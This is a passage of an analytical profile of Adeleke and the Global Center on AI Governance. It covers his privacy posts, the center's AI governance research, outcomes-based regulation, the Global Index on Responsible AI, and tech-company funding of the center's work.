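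CIPESA's *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa* also argued for flexible data flows under well-defined common frameworks, which it said could create jobs and help trade within Africa. Kugler returned to the subject with Neha Mishra in *International Community in the Global Digital Economy* (Mishra and Kugler 2024), which called global digital integration desirable for most states but found no systematic framework for pursuing it through trade agreements.

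African states have since adopted a Digital Trade Protocol and an annex on cross-border data transfers. In a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, Abdulquadir (2026) examined how the protocol and annex interact with national law in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, the countries Adeleke had compared. A continental rule will change little for a company in Lagos or Nairobi if national regulators keep applying older, stricter rules.

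### Privacy work in Canada

Official records confirm one of Adeleke's Canadian posts, on the Nova Scotia Human Rights Commission. He joined on 11 October 2022 for a three-year term, according to the Commission's *Five Nova Scotians Appointed to Human Rights Commission* (2022), which described him as a lawyer "specializing in data privacy". The Government of Nova Scotia thanked him as an outgoing commissioner on 10 October 2025 in *New Human Rights Commission Chair Appointed* (2025), so he appears to have served the full term.

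The post differed from his earlier staff job at the South African commission. Nova Scotia's commissioners meet six times a year and receive $100 per half day plus expenses. They set the commission's direction and make decisions such as whether to refer a discrimination complaint to a board of inquiry.

The evidence for his other Canadian positions is weaker. The Org lists him, without dates, as a former access to information and privacy advisor at Nova Scotia Health, the provincial health authority, and a former data privacy manager at CGI, an information technology company based in Montreal. It also credits him with putting privacy strategies into practice at Nova Scotia Health.

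The health authority job would have combined his two specialisms. Nova Scotia's access and privacy laws both apply to health authorities, as the Government of Nova Scotia (2025) noted when it appointed a new review officer. If a journalist asks a hospital for records about deaths in its emergency department, someone has to decide what the public may see and which details would identify a patient.

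A speaker's biography for MDR Strategy's *AI in Regulation Conference 2026* lists him as a member of the Nova Scotia Bar and an assistant professor in commercial law at the Sobey School of Business, part of Saint Mary's University in Halifax. The biography also calls him an associate professor at Wits, where his appointment was a visiting one, so his post at Saint Mary's may be less permanent than "assistant professor" suggests.

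## Responsible AI research and the Global Center on AI Governance

Adeleke moved into AI research through the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The Observatory predates the Center, which now runs it, and was first based at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation in Cape Town. An early project page, AI4D Africa's *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, names only one person, Alison Gillwald, who then led Research ICT Africa. The Observatory planned to study how AI affects race, gender, ethnicity and elections. It also planned to study what laws could hold governments and companies to account for using AI, which overlapped with Adeleke's existing work on corporate accountability.

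Civic Tech Field Guide's *African AI Observatory* dates the Observatory to 2022, but a project report by the African Observatory on Responsible AI (2024) covers 2021 to 2023, so some work probably began before the launch.

It is hard to tell what Adeleke did there in those years. The project report credits "The African Observatory Team" and no individual authors. The Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a public research body in South Africa, had a project with the same name. HSRC's *African Observatory on responsible AI* lists Rachel Adams as the project's leader, along with two team members, but does not list Adeleke. His role is clearer from March 2024, when he and a co-author published the Observatory's paper on AI regulation. AI4D's *Rachel Adams* names Adams and Adeleke as principal investigators of the Observatory's second phase. So he now leads it with Adams but does not appear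 to have founded it.

### Who runs the Center, and who pays for it

Adams and Adeleke both signed the founders' note in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which dates the founding to early 2024. Some later pages, including AI4D's profile of Adams, call her "the Founder", but the joint note is better evidence of who founded the Center.

Adams is chief executive officer and Adeleke is executive director, titles that in many organisations would describe the same job. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) gives some idea of how they divide the work. Adams reviews the past year, and Adeleke sets out the coming year's research, courses and support for governments. Both also sit on the board of directors, which oversees the management and has only one other member, the education scholar Crain Soudien. The Center has since added an international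 advisory board, whose role is only advisory.

In January 2026 the University of Cambridge appointed Adams research professor and executive director of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. She seems to have kept her job at the Center. The annual report mentions the Cambridge appointment but still lists her as chief executive and Adeleke as executive director. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reproduces a July 2026 statement that calls her "founder and CEO". Globethics' *Rachel Adams* lists both jobs too, though "Founding CEO" could also describe someone who has left.

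Most of the Center's large projects depend on the AI4D programme. Through it, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) fund the Observatory, the Global Index on Responsible AI and a newer hub on AI safety. According to FCDO, the programme's second phase is worth £63.6 million over five years, including £53 million from Britain. That money covers work across Africa and Asia, and the Center receives only part of it. The Center's other funders include the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and South Africa's science department.

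### Setting the outcome, leaving the method open

Outcomes-based regulation sets the results that a company or public body must achieve and lets it choose the means. Adeleke and Akinwale (2024) proposed it as a model for Africa in *Responsible AI Governance in Africa*, with governments defining the results and the institutions they regulate helping to design how to achieve them. They wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed and support sustainable and inclusive development.

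For example, a Kenyan app might use AI to decide who gets a loan. Adeleke had criticised this kind of lender in his work on data localisation. A conventional rule might forbid the app to read a borrower's contact list, but the lender could comply and start tracking the borrower's location instead. An outcomes-based rule might require that women who would repay a loan are no more likely to be refused than men who would, and that every rejected applicant gets an accurate explanation within a week. The lender could choose its own model, data and checks, and the rule would still apply when it replaced them.

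The lender also couldn't easily blame the software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) classes data protection and British financial regulation as outcome-based and points out that, at least in theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant under such rules. Rules on platform content instead require a company to use care and skill in managing risks, so a platform could take every reasonable precaution, let some harm through and still have complied. European data protection law also requires a company to demonstrate that it has complied. How far the outcome-based approach holds for highly autonomous AI is less settled. Britain's financial regulator seemed unlikely to accept AI autonomy as an excuse, but an official review in 2026 left the matter to future reform of liability law.

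The main objection is that a weak regulator may be unable to tell whether a company has achieved the outcome. A regulator can check a ban on reading contact lists fairly easily by inspecting the app. To check the rule on refusals, it would need the lender's records and staff who could analyse them. It would also need to know which rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody can observe because they never received loans. The lender could approve a small random sample of people it would normally reject and see whether they repay, but the regulator would have to know enough to ask for that.

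Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, in an article reposted as Spill's *AI regulation in Africa*, pointed out that many African countries have passed data protection laws without setting up bodies to oversee them, or have set up bodies that lack the resources to enforce them. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, similarly questioned whether African governments could implement the AI policies they were proposing.

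Adeleke and Akinwale gave companies and the public a role in shaping and enforcing the rules, which suggests a partial answer. If the lender has to prove it met the standard, the regulator has less to investigate, although someone still has to judge the proof. Public participation looks like a weaker safeguard for now, because borrowers are unlikely to complain about a model if they don't know it rejected them. The Center's module in a national survey, based on 3,095 interviews, found that around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means.

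Adeleke's more practical response has been to train regulators. He co-wrote a playbook for data protection authorities, published in July 2025 and piloted with South Africa's Information Regulator. Training would help with the loan example, but it wouldn't give regulators a budget or enough staff. His plans for 2026 include a study of whether enforceable AI laws are feasible in Africa, with Kenya as the test case, which suggests he regards the problem as unsolved.

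A second difficulty is how precisely governments define the outcome. Ugwumba argued in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* (2026) that "development" is too vague to regulate with, because it can justify both sides of almost any dispute. He wanted objectives a regulator could test, such as equal minimum wages for outsourced AI workers and people in equivalent domestic jobs. Testable objectives are compatible with outcomes-based regulation and may even be a good example of it, but his argument counts against making "sustainable and inclusive development" the standard a company has to meet. He also gave enforceable data localisation, which Adeleke had argued against, as an example of a testable duty.

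### Trade and common rules

The Center extended its work on regulation to trade in September 2024 with a brief, AI4D's *AI and International Trade* (2024). The brief recommends fairer data governance, technology transfer to narrow gaps in skills and infrastructure, and harmonised rules across Africa to lower companies' compliance costs. Adeleke had made a similar case for common rules on data transfers.

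Harmonisation is awkward to combine with flexible regulation, though. If Kenya and Nigeria define a fair lending outcome differently, a lender working in both countries has to meet two standards. A shared definition would avoid this, but each country would give up some freedom to adapt it. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* later recommended interoperability, in which countries keep different systems but base them on shared principles. This would reduce the conflict, but a lender would still need to know what each regulator accepted as proof.

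### Measuring responsible AI

The Index measures how far countries have put responsible AI into practice, while many other indices concentrate on investment and innovation. The first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, 41 of them in Africa. Adeleke was second of its seven authors. It assessed 19 themes, such as gender equality, across three dimensions: human rights and AI, responsible AI governance, and national capacity. Eleven regional hubs and more than 140 country researchers gathered the evidence. They provided local knowledge that a desk study from Cape Town or London would have missed, but having so many researchers made consistency harder to achieve, which is partly why the Center trained them and reviewed their work.

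The Netherlands ranked first in the Index. The Index's first takeaway, in the words of the Global Center on AI Governance, was that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI". A government can publish a strategy without giving anyone a way to challenge an algorithm's decision. The Index also found that mechanisms to protect human rights were limited and that gender equality remained a critical gap.

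The Index's use in Colombia's draft AI policy and in Oxford Insights' index of government readiness is better evidence of its influence than its citation in nine assessments of countries' readiness for ethical AI under a UNESCO programme. The Global Center on AI Governance included those nine citations in its evidence of the Index's influence, but UNESCO had appointed the Observatory's own team to lead the assessments in those nine countries, so the citations show little about what outsiders thought of the Index.

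The second edition came out on 8 July 2026 and compared 135 countries. National strategies, laws and international commitments had increased, but enforcement, oversight and transparency had not kept pace, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The weakest area was governments' own use of AI in public services, which can affect access to welfare, healthcare and housing. This strengthens the objection to outcomes-based regulation, since a government that doesn't monitor its own AI systems will probably struggle to check a private company's. The Center revised its measurement framework between editions, so a change in a country's score may partly reflect the new method.

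### Advice to governments and international bodies

Adeleke's biographies credit him with shaping several important documents. The records confirm that he took part in most of the processes that produced them but rarely show what he changed.

The Nigerian government appointed Adeleke to a four-day workshop to draft a national AI strategy, according to a May note from the Global Center on AI Governance (2024). The Center's annual report describes the appointment as membership of a committee set up by the communications minister. Nigeria released the strategy in August 2024, but Ugwumba dates it to April 2025, so the earlier text may have been a draft. More than 120 experts contributed, according to a facilitator's biography on the Global Inclusive Growth Summit website, and Adeleke's share cannot be identified.

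He had a more senior role in South Africa, where he joined the working group on the national AI strategy with Adams and their colleague Mark Gaffley and chaired its workstream on trust and regulation. The group first met in April 2024, and two years later the strategy was still unfinished. In his message for 2026, Adeleke promised to keep working on it with the government and treated it as separate from South Africa's national AI policy. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) found that the draft policy followed the African Union's emphasis on digital sovereignty, economic empowerment and data justice. Adeleke's role in the strategy does not by itself show that he shaped the policy's approach.

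The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors human rights for the African Union, consulted Adeleke and Adams on its study of AI, robotics and other new technologies. Adeleke attended a validation workshop in May 2024, where experts normally comment on an existing draft, and gave more input that October. He was therefore a reviewer of the study, possibly an influential one, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of it. The Center's records do not make clear what the Commission did with the study afterwards.

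According to MDR Strategy's speaker biography of him, Adeleke led the development of a report on governments as providers of data for AI. The report was for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings together governments and experts. The subject fits his earlier work on access to public records and data protection. The claim that he led the report rests on this biography alone, which doesn't include the report's date or whether any government adopted its recommendations.

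The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has since appointed him to a technology policy committee and made him chair of its Africa subcommittee. He and Adams have also joined a working group that the United Nations convened on how different countries' AI rules can fit together. Adams helped draft the African Union's continental AI strategy. Adeleke had no comparable role in it, but he attended a later workshop on implementing it.

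### Teaching, safety and plans for 2026

Adeleke coordinates the Center's short courses at two South African universities. The first course at the University of Pretoria had 17 seminars in one week and drew 50 people from 20 African countries, including policymakers and data protection commissioners. The University of Cape Town's pilot had 20 participants and ran for 12 weeks. He also trained policy analysts at Nigeria's information technology agency. Teaching officials is one way to build the capacity that outcomes-based regulation requires, but attendance figures don't show whether the training changes how they regulate.

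Adeleke's most prominent recent publication on AI safety is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025). It proposes an African AI safety institute, an annual forum at African Union level, and early warning systems with tests in at least 25 African languages. It also calls for more public education and for governance grounded in human rights. Adeleke is the seventh of its 25 authors, so he supports these positions, but they are not his alone. One of his co-authors, Matthew Smith, works for IDRC, which funds the Center.

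Adeleke's message in the 2025/2026 annual report is a better guide to his own priorities. He announced a report on AI and jobs in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, and another on whether African governments could realistically implement the commitments in their AI strategies. He also planned a toolkit to help policymakers write enforceable AI laws. He wanted a future for AI that is "just, inclusive and shaped by African priorities", a goal broad enough for almost anyone to accept. The planned studies are more useful because they could show which strategies lack a budget or a responsible agency.

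### Work commissioned by technology companies

Meta commissioned the Global Center on AI Governance's study of AI in Africa, published in April 2025. The Center listed it under "Other Funded Activities". The same project produced three policy briefs, two of them about open-source AI, models that other people can download and adapt. Meta was then promoting its own downloadable models, Llama, and stood to gain if African governments favoured that approach. African developers could gain too, since such models are often cheaper to build on. Meta's interest is a reason to check the briefs' recommendations against work it didn't pay for, though it doesn't make them wrong. One possible comparison, listed on the Center's *Research* page, is an article on the security risks of open-source models that the Center published two months before the briefs.

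Meta's regional policy team commissioned another report, published in February 2026, on aligning AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Meta's director of privacy for the same region, Ololade Shyllon, sits on the advisory board of the Global Center on AI Governance. In 2025, Google commissioned work on data protection and AI testing, including training material for African data protection authorities, which are responsible for regulating companies such as Google. It also paid for the first run of a course on the economics of AI at Wits. The Center discloses all of this but lists Meta and Google as partners rather than funders.

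Ugwumba's criticism of Nigeria's strategy applies here, although he doesn't mention Adeleke or the Center. Meta, Google and Microsoft helped create the workshop where the strategy took shape, which was apparently the one Adeleke attended. Google also committed $2.1 million to support the strategy. Ugwumba called this a conflict of interest because the companies were helping to write rules that might later bind them. In his view, the language of development made their involvement look like assistance.

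Adeleke does not appear to have answered this criticism. Adams describes the Center as independent, and it has taken positions that technology companies may dislike, such as its demand to the UN that Africans receive a fair share of the economic value created from their data. He could argue that outcomes-based regulation needs companies' expertise, because they know best how their systems work. But in his model, governments define the outcomes and companies help design the means. In 2026 he planned a series of events with Google on the priorities that should shape South Africa's national AI policy. Other groups will take part, but choosing a policy's priorities is much closer to defining outcomes than to designing means.
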